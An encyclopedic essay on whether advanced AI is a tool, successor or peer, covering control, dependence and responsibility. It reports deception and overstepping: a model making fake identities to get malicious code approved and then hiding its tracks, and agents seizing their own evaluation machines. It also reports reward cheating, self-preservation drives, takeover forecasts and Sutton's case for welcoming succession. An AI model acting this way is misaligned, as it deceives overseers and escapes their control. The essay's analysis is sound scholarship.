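# Advanced AI as tool, successor or peer: control, dependence and the division of responsibility

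## What the three framings claim and where they came from

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can write, reason, plan and act on tasks that used to need a skilled person. People disagree about whether it is a tool, a successor that will (or should) take humanity's place, or a peer. Each view implies different answers to who should control AI, who depends on whom, and who is responsible when it does harm. Advanced AI has made these questions urgent, but two pioneers of the field were already debating them in the journal *Science* in 1960, when learning machines could do little more than play a good game of checkers.

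In the tool framing, AI is, or should remain, an instrument, and the people who set its ends are responsible for its use. In the successor framing, AI will, or should, take over humanity's leading place in the world. In the peer framing, AI is a fellow actor, or people should treat it as one, either because it works beside them as a partner or because it has its own standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake or that the law ought to recognise it.

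These definitions mix claims about what machines are now, forecasts of what they will become, and prescriptions for how people ought to build or treat them. Each kind of claim needs different evidence. An experiment on a current model provides evidence about what machines are now, but much weaker evidence about systems twenty years away, and it cannot by itself establish what people ought to build.

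One person can therefore hold different framings at different levels. A researcher might think today's chatbots have no aims of their own, expect later systems to acquire aims and push humanity aside, and so want a law that lets companies build only tools. She applies the tool framing to the present and to policy, and the successor framing to the future, without contradicting herself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction through AI, comes close to this position. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev found a forecast in MIRI's problem statement that AI smarter than people would pursue its own objectives and disempower them, along with a call to halt or strictly regulate its development.

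How people use a machine can also differ from what it is. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which its author calls any computing machine "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah, who studies how people seek information, accepts this description of the machines but worries that it may understate the practical stakes, because people deploy the systems as if they had agency.

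### Who directs, who relies and who answers

| Framing | Who sets the ends | Who can overrule whom | Who depends on whom | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | People: the maker, the owner or the user | People can overrule the machine at any point | The machine depends on people for its purposes; people keep the ability to do without it | The people and companies that make, deploy or use it |
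| Successor | AI systems, whether they seize the role or people hand it over | AI can overrule people, who cannot reverse its decisions | People depend on AI for their welfare and perhaps their survival | Unsettled: no person directs events, and nobody has shown how a ruling machine would answer |
| Peer | Both, jointly or each for itself | Each can refuse or correct the other within limits | Each depends on the other | People and companies share the burden, possibly with the AI itself if it has standing |

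The three framings are idealized, and real arrangements mix them. For example, a firm can keep selling a product as a tool long after its customers have lost the means to work without it.

### Agent, control and dependence

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. This definition requires neither consciousness nor moral responsibility, though many writers use stricter ones. Fourie (2026) describes the range of views in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. In what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the standard view, an agent must have mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause its intentional acts. Floridi's alternative treats agency as a matter of degree, with interactivity at the low end and autonomy and adaptability higher up. A stricter view ties agency to the way living things maintain themselves, and Barandiaran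 and Almendros conclude from it that current language models are not agents.

Much of the public argument is about this threshold. The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent"; Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, quotes the remark and asserts the reverse. On the thin definition, a system can be both. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes autonomous agency, in which a system pursues goals that it generated or that people have fully transferred to it, from delegated agency, in which it acts for a principal (the person it serves) under limited authority. A delegated agent can be a tool in every respect that matters for control. The paper focuses mainly on "symbiotic" agency, in which the agent stays continuously coupled to its principal. This resembles the peer framing, but the paper classes it as a form of delegation because the agent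 still acts for its principal.

Current agents can carry out long chains of action without a person approving each step. Fourie recounts a cyber-security test that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had not yet released. In the test, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

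Control is the ability to set a system's goals, understand what it does, and stop or correct it in time. All three matter, because an off switch is little use to someone who cannot tell that anything has gone wrong. Researchers who study how people work with software often use the word more narrowly. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of that literature, uses "agency" for the intention that starts an action and "control" for the means of carrying it out. In this sense, a person can keep the agency while the machine has much of the control, which fits much of present-day delegation.

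How much direction people keep also varies from task to task. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations with AI on a five-step scale from Shao and colleagues. At one end, the AI handles the task alone. In the middle, person and machine work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At the other end, the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. The same system may fall at different points on the scale for different tasks, so "partner" can be a fair description of its role in one task but not of the system in general.

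People depend on a system when they cannot do without it, or when doing without it would be worse than they are willing to accept. Dependence differs from heavy use and from loss of control. A hospital depends on its electricity supply but still decides what to plug in. Dependence can weaken control, however. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes how AI could become so embedded in infrastructure that people find they cannot shut it down, or hesitate to do so even if they still can, while competition pushes organisations to delegate more and more decisions to it.

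### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose a company's software agent pays a forged invoice. The agent is causally responsible for the loss because it made the transfer. A person can be causally responsible for harm, but so can a falling branch. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and it might fall on a manager who switched off the checks knowing that the agent could not detect forgeries. Legal responsibility depends on rules about who must pay or face punishment, and the company may still owe the real supplier even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. Besides these kinds of responsibility for past harm, there is a duty to repair the checks before the next invoice arrives, which can fall on someone who had no part in the original mistake.

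Legal status and moral status are separate questions. As Fourie points out, a corporation owns property, signs contracts and faces lawsuits in its own name, while philosophers still dispute whether it has intentions apart from those of its members. A newborn is also a legal person and can hold rights, but cannot make a contract. So a proposal to give an AI system some legal capacity need not assume that the system can be morally guilty, and the legal question remains open even if it cannot. The issue already arises in practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic have reported unauthorised actions by AI systems. According to Fourie, nobody has attributed these actions to the company as a whole or to the developers who set up the tests.

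### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on automation in Chicago, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and so must always remain open to human correction.

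Wiener argued that people may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but that this understanding can come long after the machine has finished, when criticism is useless. As evidence, he cited checkers programs that revised their own weighting of positions in light of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it, with tactics that could be quite unforeseen. An operator who has the power to intervene also needs the information to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt making bottles he could not sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months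 earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use such machines had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener also argued from slavery that a slaveholder wants a slave who is both obedient and intelligent enough to help, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that improvements in machines bring closer the machine dominance that the writer Samuel Butler foretold in the nineteenth century.

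Arthur Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He worked at IBM and had built a checkers program that learned from play, the kind of machine Wiener had put forward as evidence. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves an extract in which he argues that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, barring occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Its apparent intentions, he argues, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The version quoted in the newsletter Pessimists Archive includes the jab "Wiener to the contrary", which the other extract omits.

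Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel was concerned with where a machine's aims come from, and Wiener with whether people can catch a mistake in time, so both could be right. The bottle factory has no will, yet it ruins its owner by carrying out his program exactly. Trouble would also start with Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", because a rule for deriving new aims can produce some that the programmer never imagined. Wiener therefore has the stronger argument about control, but Samuel's is stronger on responsibility, because if every intention traces back to a programmer, there is always a person to question. It is harder to say what that person deserves for a result he or she could neither foresee nor stop.

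Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". That was reasonable for the computers of the day, but it settles little about far more capable ones. The same comments show that Wiener was the one who had changed his view. In 1952 Wiener had seen no danger of an independent will in machines, only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to what Samuel told him in 1960.

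Even Wiener's later work does not fit one framing. He feared that machines would come to dominate and described person and machine as two agencies foreign to each other, coupled in a common purpose, but he discussed the machine throughout as a means to human ends. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, he warns readers not to expect "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on them (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2019). J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 essay on man-computer symbiosis is an early source for the idea of AI as a working partner.

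### How others sort the field

Margaryan, who defends the tool view, sorts public and academic talk about AI by whether it treats AI as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool. These categories closely, but not exactly, match successor, peer and tool. "Competitor" also covers ordinary job losses, which need not lead to machine rule, and "collaborator" barely allows for the idea that an AI might have its own interests.

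Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines according to what people expect to happen. Much of the disagreement concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence keeps it under control and gains overwhelming military and economic superiority. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of it and dies out or is left permanently powerless. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks without overturning the basic structure of economies and states. Because the scheme classifies forecasts, it has no separate category for people who would welcome succession or for those who think humans owe AI anything.

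The dominance doctrine exposes a weakness in the tool framing as usually stated. A superintelligence that obeys its operators is a tool to them, but everyone else would face a power they could neither overrule nor escape. "People are in control" would be true of only very few people. Hipólito and Podosky (2025) make a related point in *Beyond control*. They distinguish four positions by whether people can control AI and whether it is neutral in its values. The plain tool view is the one they call value-free instrumentalism. They prefer the position that AI is controllable and value-laden. They argue that AI that seems out of control is often controlled by organisations whose motives may not match the public interest.

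Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three narratives of AI risk by their vision of the future, their social values, their view of science and technology, and how much room they leave for human choice. One camp warns of existential catastrophe, "accelerationists" want development unrestrained, and critical scholars stress present harms such as surveillance and labour exploitation. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the path of the technology as fixed in advance. This criticism fits the critical camp poorly, since they find in its text an insistence that communities can reshape or refuse AI. Because they use one text per camp, their comparison shows how each position's ideas fit together better than it shows what most of its adherents believe.

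*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected 12,000 metaphors for AI from the American public, and the dominant ones range from tools and teachers to pets and thieves. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed specialists and found two clusters. The first sees AI as a controllable tool, thinks talk of catastrophe is overstated and expects to be able to switch off a misbehaving system. The second sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects drives towards self-preservation to emerge. Of the 111 respondents, 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced systems will develop self-preservation drives. Neither cluster saw AI as a peer, although 57 percent of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Only about one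 in ten of those invited replied, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks expert debates down into their premises to find where opponents disagree. In the debates over existential risk and jobs, it finds that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about which outcomes would be good. Differences in values account for more of the disagreement in a third debate, which includes the question of whether chatbots can relieve loneliness.

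## The case for treating advanced AI as a tool

Defenders of treating advanced AI as a tool claim that people set the goals of machines and can go on doing so. They also argue that people should not build machines they could not use as tools, whether because the machines would escape control or because they would have interests of their own.

### Ownership and responsibility

Joanna Bryson, then a computer scientist at the University of Bath, combined the two claims in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She counts as a robot any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action, which includes a digital assistant that listens and talks. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, not people whom others own. Her argument, with one step filled in from her later writing, runs roughly as follows:

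1. People design, make and own robots, and no robot would exist without deliberate human decisions.
2. People determine a robot's goals, either directly or by specifying its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence.
3. People who own a thing and determine its goals are responsible for what it does, as they are with any other tool.
4. Responsibility for a robot's actions therefore stays with its makers, owners and operators.
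5. People will own whatever they manufacture, and it is wrong to own something to which they have moral obligations.
6. Makers can choose whether to give robots the traits that would create such obligations.
7. Makers should therefore build only robots to which nobody owes anything.

Bryson explains the step about ownership most clearly in a blog post, *Clones should not be slaves* (2015). She agrees with a critic that nobody should own a "moral subject", and concludes that nobody should manufacture one. She states the same conclusion in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, writing that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". In the blog post, she adds that simple intelligence, the connection of perception to action, does not make something a moral subject.

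Bryson would assign responsibility for AI by the ordinary rules for tools. The operator is usually at fault for damage, but can sue the company that made the tool if poor manufacturing caused the malfunction. She compares blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, as "bad apples" while ignoring the chain of command. She also gives the example of an unstaffed railway station. If a train fails to stop there, nobody can apologise or find a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. The railway has saved a salary, but it has also lowered the standard of service it answers for, from what a person could reasonably do to what a machine can do.

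Bryson also advises makers on how to keep owners free of obligations to their robots. They should continuously back up a robot's memory and mass-produce its body, so that nobody in a burning building hesitates over whether to save the robot or a person. They should also avoid making it look human and give owners access to its program as well as its social interface. She is partly concerned about time and attention, since people can maintain only a limited number of relationships. She accepts that an isolated person may still benefit from an artificial companion, as isolated elderly people do from dogs.

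Her claim about goals is close to Samuel's reply to Wiener. It extends to learning machines only because she counts choosing how a machine learns as an indirect way of setting its goals. That is a reasonable basis for deciding who should pay for damage, since a company chose to build and sell the machine, but it leaves the same doubt about blame as Samuel's argument. The claim that makers can leave out the morally relevant traits has a different weakness, since makers would have to know which traits those are.

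### What people would lose

Bryson's argument is mainly about duties, while the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, start from what makes a human life go well. Following Aristotle, they hold that people flourish by exercising their capacities for reason, communication and cooperation, and that AI systems should be "intelligent tools" that help them do so. In their view, people first decide which ends are worth pursuing and which means are acceptable, and only then use the tool. They argue that AI systems work towards a given goal but cannot consider whether they ought to pursue it, and that this is true even of the systems imagined by those who believe human-level AI is imminent.

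They therefore object to some uses of AI as a tool, even when it is fully obedient. They are happy for machines to take over dangerous or demeaning work, but they oppose systematically replacing people in work that provides achievement, friendship and standing among equals. They doubt that AI will raise productivity enough to fund a basic income that covers lost wages, and they argue that even a sufficient income would not replace these other goods. They think games could not replace them either, because much of the achievement in nursing or plumbing comes from the worth of the result. They want workers to have a say in how AI enters the workplace, and point to German co-determination, which gives workers a voice on company boards.

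Margaryan uses a demanding definition of agency, which requires forethought, intention, and the ability to regulate and reflect on one's own conduct. She argues that machines currently lack these features and that talk of "collaboration" with them blurs the difference between people and artefacts. Even when AI is treated as a tool, she thinks people can come to depend on it and on the logic built into it, and lose autonomy and privacy as a result.

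Progress in AI could weaken both arguments, though not equally. In 2024 Ober and Tasioulas cited errors that no normal person would make as a sign that language models lacked common sense, but evidence of that sort dates quickly. Their argument about who should choose the ends will last longer, because it would still apply to a machine that made no such errors. They also don't rule out future systems with understanding and practical reasoning comparable to a person's, so they don't claim that AI will always be a tool.

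### Automation without loss of control

Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control, so a very capable system can still be a tool. He thinks designers assume this trade-off because of a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, which runs along a single line from human control to full computer autonomy. He replaces it with separate axes for human control and automation, so that a design can be high or low on each. He illustrates the four combinations with familiar products and with four designs for a medical device that gives patients pain relief.

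| Human control | Automation | Familiar product | Pain-relief design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mousetrap | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
| Low | High | Airbag | A machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High | Low | Piano | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents overdosing |
| High | High | Phone camera | The patient squeezes a trigger, software works out a suitable dose, and hospital staff monitor the devices |

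The pain-relief designs show that a person can contribute information as well as a safeguard. Body sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels, so the fully automatic version lacks what the trigger supplies. Shneiderman does not recommend high human control everywhere. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and on jet aircraft an interlock rightly stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so confident in an automatic flight-control system that they left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it.

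Shneiderman also rejects describing computers as teammates or collaborators, because people and computers have different strengths and designers do better when they exploit those differences. The paper supports the framework with examples but does not test it, and Shneiderman says that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Most of his successful examples are devices whose effects the user sees quickly and can correct, for instance by retaking a photograph. But a payment or message sent by a software agent may be impossible to reverse.

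The phone camera also combines control and automation by dividing the work. The person decides what to photograph, and the software sets the focus and aperture. A person could direct an agent in a similar way, by choosing the goal and a spending limit and leaving the steps to the software. This gives her high control only if she can tell, before it is too late to intervene, whether the steps still serve what she wanted.

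### Control as AI spreads

A well-designed product can still become hard to control once millions of people and companies use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that society has more time and more means to respond than this suggests. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing methods, building applications and adopting those applications, each of which happens at its own pace. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they argue, adoption lags decades behind technical capability because institutions and regulators slow it down.

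In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there are many points at which to intervene. They do not expect the effects to be small, and they say their forecast of slow change does not depend on AI capabilities ceasing to improve. Their example of institutional delay is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The example suggests that delays that give people time to respond can also keep them from improvements they want.

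Their argument about safety is independent of the previous one. They claim that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's own aims match human ones, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their proposed methods include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the practice of giving a system only the access its task requires. They respond similarly to the fear that AI will improve itself beyond control, arguing that many limits on a system's power are, and should be, outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a bank's rule that a person must sign large transfers still applies when the software becomes more capable.

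*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The effects might be gradual at first and still become unlike anything electricity led to. The bank example suggests a more specific problem, since the rule's effectiveness depends on the person who signs. Mythos 5 tried to exploit this kind of weakness when it used fake identities in the test that Fourie described.

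Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Much of their confidence in human checks should depend on that prediction. If it is wrong, restricting what a system can access will protect people better than requiring a person's approval. Companies can also remove either safeguard to keep up with competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that this would be a human choice, and they call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. But the claim that people can keep control is then less reassuring, because it depends on people continuing to choose to keep it.

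### A superintelligent tool

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to build it and keep it a tool. His essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes systems that would outperform humans in particular domains but have limited autonomy and stay "subordinate" and "controllable". Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would accept less than maximum capability to keep humans in control.

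Suleyman is much less confident about control than Narayanan and Kapoor. He writes that nobody he has met can explain reassuringly how to contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and that every laboratory and government would have to do so indefinitely. He proposes avoiding the hardest version of the problem by keeping systems narrow. His main example is a Microsoft diagnostic system that, he says, solved 85 percent of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges, compared with about 20 percent at best for human doctors. The result supports his claim that a specialised system can far exceed specialists, but it is weak evidence about control because a system that solves published cases treats no patients and has little opportunity to do harm.

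In the same essay, Suleyman promises an AI companion to everyone who wants one, personalised to the user's life and able to push back in the user's interest. It is hard to see how such a companion would stay within one domain. He says that it should support human relationships and not replace them, but Bryson wrote her chapter to oppose marketing machines as companions at all. Suleyman also concedes that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and that overcoming this will take coordination among companies and governments.

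Suleyman is closer to Bryson on machine consciousness. According to *Mustafa Suleyman discusses AI superintelligence, labor impact, and Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI*, an item on the news aggregator Feedbagel, he criticised Anthropic for speculating in Claude's "constitution" about whether the model is conscious. Bryson favours such caution because she thinks people who mistake machines for persons misdirect their care and their blame. Her reason applies only if the machine has no interests. A company could train a system never to seem conscious without learning anything about whether it is.

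### Harari's objection

Harari objects that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and so could take power away from people. Margaryan quotes this objection and rejects it, arguing that AI lacks the features of real agency. A defender of the tool framing does not have to deny that AI has agency. Bryson calls a digital assistant "an agent, an actor" in the same chapter in which she calls robots tools. For her, it is a tool because people own it and its goals derive from theirs, and both remain true when it acts without step-by-step instructions.

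The ability to invent does not make AI more than a tool either. Ober and Tasioulas give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which observers thought no human player would have made. AlphaGo invented the move as a means to an end that people had given it. This answers Harari's claim that an agent cannot be a tool, but not his worry about power, since an unforeseen means can do as much damage as a bad end. The dominance doctrine raises the same worry about machines that obey. Margaryan, citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, says that people lose agency to those who design and control the machines.

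### Would a willing servant be wronged?

The moral objection to using a highly capable machine as a tool applies even if people could keep it under control. Ober and Tasioulas think that nobody should try to build machines with human-level reason, and that if such machines existed, using them as tools would be wrong. They draw their warning from Aristotle's defence of slavery. Aristotle supposed that some people have intelligence but cannot deliberate about what is worth doing, so they need a master's direction and benefit from it. Yet he admitted that observers could not tell these "natural slaves" from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas argue that he clung to the theory because he saw no other way to get the work done on which a just community depended. Aristotle remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

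A defender of willing servitude could reply that a manufactured servant would differ from Aristotle's slaves in the most important respect. Masters overrode the slaves' own aims, but a machine designed to want only to serve would have no other aims to override. It would never have existed without that design, so nobody would have taken a freer life away from it. The defender could add that people do not choose their deepest desires either. Bryson comes close to this reasoning when she writes that a robot cannot mind frustration unless somebody programs it to, but she is describing machines without interests, the only kind she thinks people may own.

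The reply relies on the machine's contentment as evidence of good treatment, but the people who benefit from that contentment also produced it. Suppose a household robot does have interests, and would gladly stay in a burning house to save a sofa. Its gladness shows that its makers gave it a poor estimate of its own worth, not that its life matters less than the sofa. They could instead give it a proper regard for itself and the ability to reconsider and refuse. It might still choose to serve, but its owner could no longer count on that, and the robot would be closer to an employee than to a tool.

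Aristotle's mistake has less bearing on whether willing servitude is wrong in principle, because the people he described were not willing. It is better evidence that people judge such cases badly when they need the labour, and a company that sells AI labour would have a similar motive to conclude that its systems are content or feel nothing. Ober and Tasioulas also weaken their own verdict when they say that a machine with human-level reason would probably not have a human nature, and that what would be good for it is a deep and perhaps unfathomable question. If they are right, nobody can be sure whether service would be bad for it.

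This matters only if machines can have interests. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales argues that we should take that possibility seriously, because prominent theories hold that consciousness arises from certain cognitive or information-processing capacities, and future systems might, for all anyone knows, have them. He discusses Moosavi's (2023) argument that there is no reason to expect future AI to have moral status, but points out that she sets aside systems with the full range of human mental capacities, including consciousness, which would have the strongest claim to it.

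Bryson's rule against building such machines avoids the dispute over servitude, but a company can follow it only if it can tell which designs the rule excludes. If the capacities that produce consciousness also make a system useful, leaving them out may mean selling a worse product, which a competitor may be unwilling to do.

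## The case that AI will, or should, succeed humanity

Some people conclude from competition between companies that AI will take humanity's leading place in the world, and a few think it should. These claims are separate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is a high risk that AI will take control and that this would be terrible. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, thinks succession is inevitable and that people should be proud of it. Someone could also think succession would be good but expect people to prevent it.

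### How a tool could become a successor

Butler predicted in the nineteenth century that machines would succeed humanity, as Wiener noted. Today's version of the forecast adds a mechanism, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis in Arena, traces this idea to John von Neumann, who suggested in the 1950s that machines might come to improve themselves until people could no longer imagine what would follow.

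Davis argues that a brain is a physical object, so people should eventually be able to reproduce what it does in another material. She sees no reason to think human intelligence is near the highest possible level. A machine slightly more intelligent than its makers could then design one slightly more intelligent than itself, and so on. Unlike a person, who has only one brain to experiment on, the machine could copy itself, try a different change on each copy, keep the original as a backup and give every copy the changes that worked.

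The process could still slow down or stall if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them. Davis also expects a digital mind to edit its own code directly, but a current model's abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads a program. A digital mind could still use trial and error on copies of itself, though each trial would use computing power.

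Even without runaway improvement, people could gradually lose influence through the competitive pressure to delegate that Amadori and colleagues describe. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's point that refusing to use powerful AI has its own risks when other companies and countries are using it.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) doubts that either process will end in replacement. He used to believe in succession, and still expects machines to surpass people at practically everything that matters. But he argues that people want to survive, so nobody will make money by building humanity's replacement. This is a good reason to expect few companies to aim for succession, but investors already fund systems that automate AI research, and those could produce a successor by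 accident. Shapiro considers this possibility and says only that he is not convinced.

### Christiano's 2026 lectures

Christiano made the most detailed recent case for the forecast in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, but he gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

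Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he would count a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone survived.

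Part of his evidence is how fast AI is improving. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. He said AI systems now did about 40 percent of these jobs acceptably, up from less than 2 percent a year earlier. He also said AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if AI did the same for machine learning research. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but it also attracts much more money.

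He also drew on an investigation by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

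Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so outsiders cannot check it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that sceptics criticised the study's lack of rigour and pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR considered extra computing power and ruled it out as the source of the speed-up, but with so much evidence hidden, readers mostly have to trust its judgement. If each gain needs much more hardware, research by AI may speed up progress for a while without causing an intelligence explosion.

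Faster progress alone would not make machines turn against people. Christiano's other argument is that training rewards models for high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. In his main example, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks a takeover attempt would follow nearly the same course, with the main differences being that the agents would want to take over completely and would see people as obstacles.

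Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who largely shares Christiano's concern, suspects that many people will not believe such an incident could escalate beyond recovery. He lists several milder outcomes: an AI might collect its reward and lose interest in further control, it might decide that a takeover was too risky, or people might notice the problem in time to fix it. The July incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a score in ways nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that a more capable agent would want to hold power permanently, although an agent that expected people to take its score away would have a reason to stop them.

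Christiano's estimates have risen, and each comes with conditions. Patel's *Paul Christiano*, an older interview, gives his timelines as 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. The later figures in the table come from Infobae, the lectures, and Mowshowitz's account of a podcast Christiano recorded in the same month.

| When | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three | None reported |
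| November 2026, lectures | AI takeover | About 50% | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| November 2026, podcast | Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | Development does not slow down |
| November 2026, podcast | Loss of control within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Well above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them significantly |

Christiano's 50 percent figure applies to the fastest and easiest path, which he does not expect developers to take. The host who introduced the published lectures instead described the risk as perhaps 50 percent without significant additional precautions. Christiano gave no number for the path he does expect, and said only that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He added that no quantitative model exists and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.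 The estimates therefore show how alarmed a well-informed person is, and they should carry less weight than the evidence behind them.

Christiano does not think succession is inevitable. He wants developers to slow down now, until security and governance are good enough for them to stop later if they have to. He told reporters in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* that he worries people may face systems within 6 to 18 months that they could not defeat in an open conflict.

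### Sutton's argument

According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton told a conference in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents one day. He gave a fuller argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in Patel's *Richard Sutton*. The first four steps below are the premises Sutton lists there for the forecast. The remaining steps are assembled from what he says afterwards about how people should feel.

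1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.
5. Succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is therefore inevitable.
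6. The arrival of designed intelligence is one of the great stages of the universe, like the formation of stars and the beginning of life, and people should be proud of bringing it about.
7. Humanity's record is poor enough to make change attractive, and being here first does not entitle people to have the future go their way.
8. People should therefore think positively about succession.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and step 5 is the forecast Sutton draws from them. Premises 6 and 7 are mainly about value, although each starts from a factual claim about history. The final step depends on these two premises, because the first five steps alone don't imply any reason for pride.

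The empirical premises are less certain than Sutton suggests. People could agree to stop one kind of research without agreeing on how to run the world, so premise 1 does not establish premise 3. Premise 4 fits the relation between humans and other animals, but it fits human societies poorly, because brilliant scientists often work for governments led by less brilliant people. A defender could reply that the gap between people and superintelligence would be more like the one between people and animals. That may be true, but "over time" sets no deadline and the conclusion also counts augmented humans as successors, so step 5 could be true even if machines never rule anyone.

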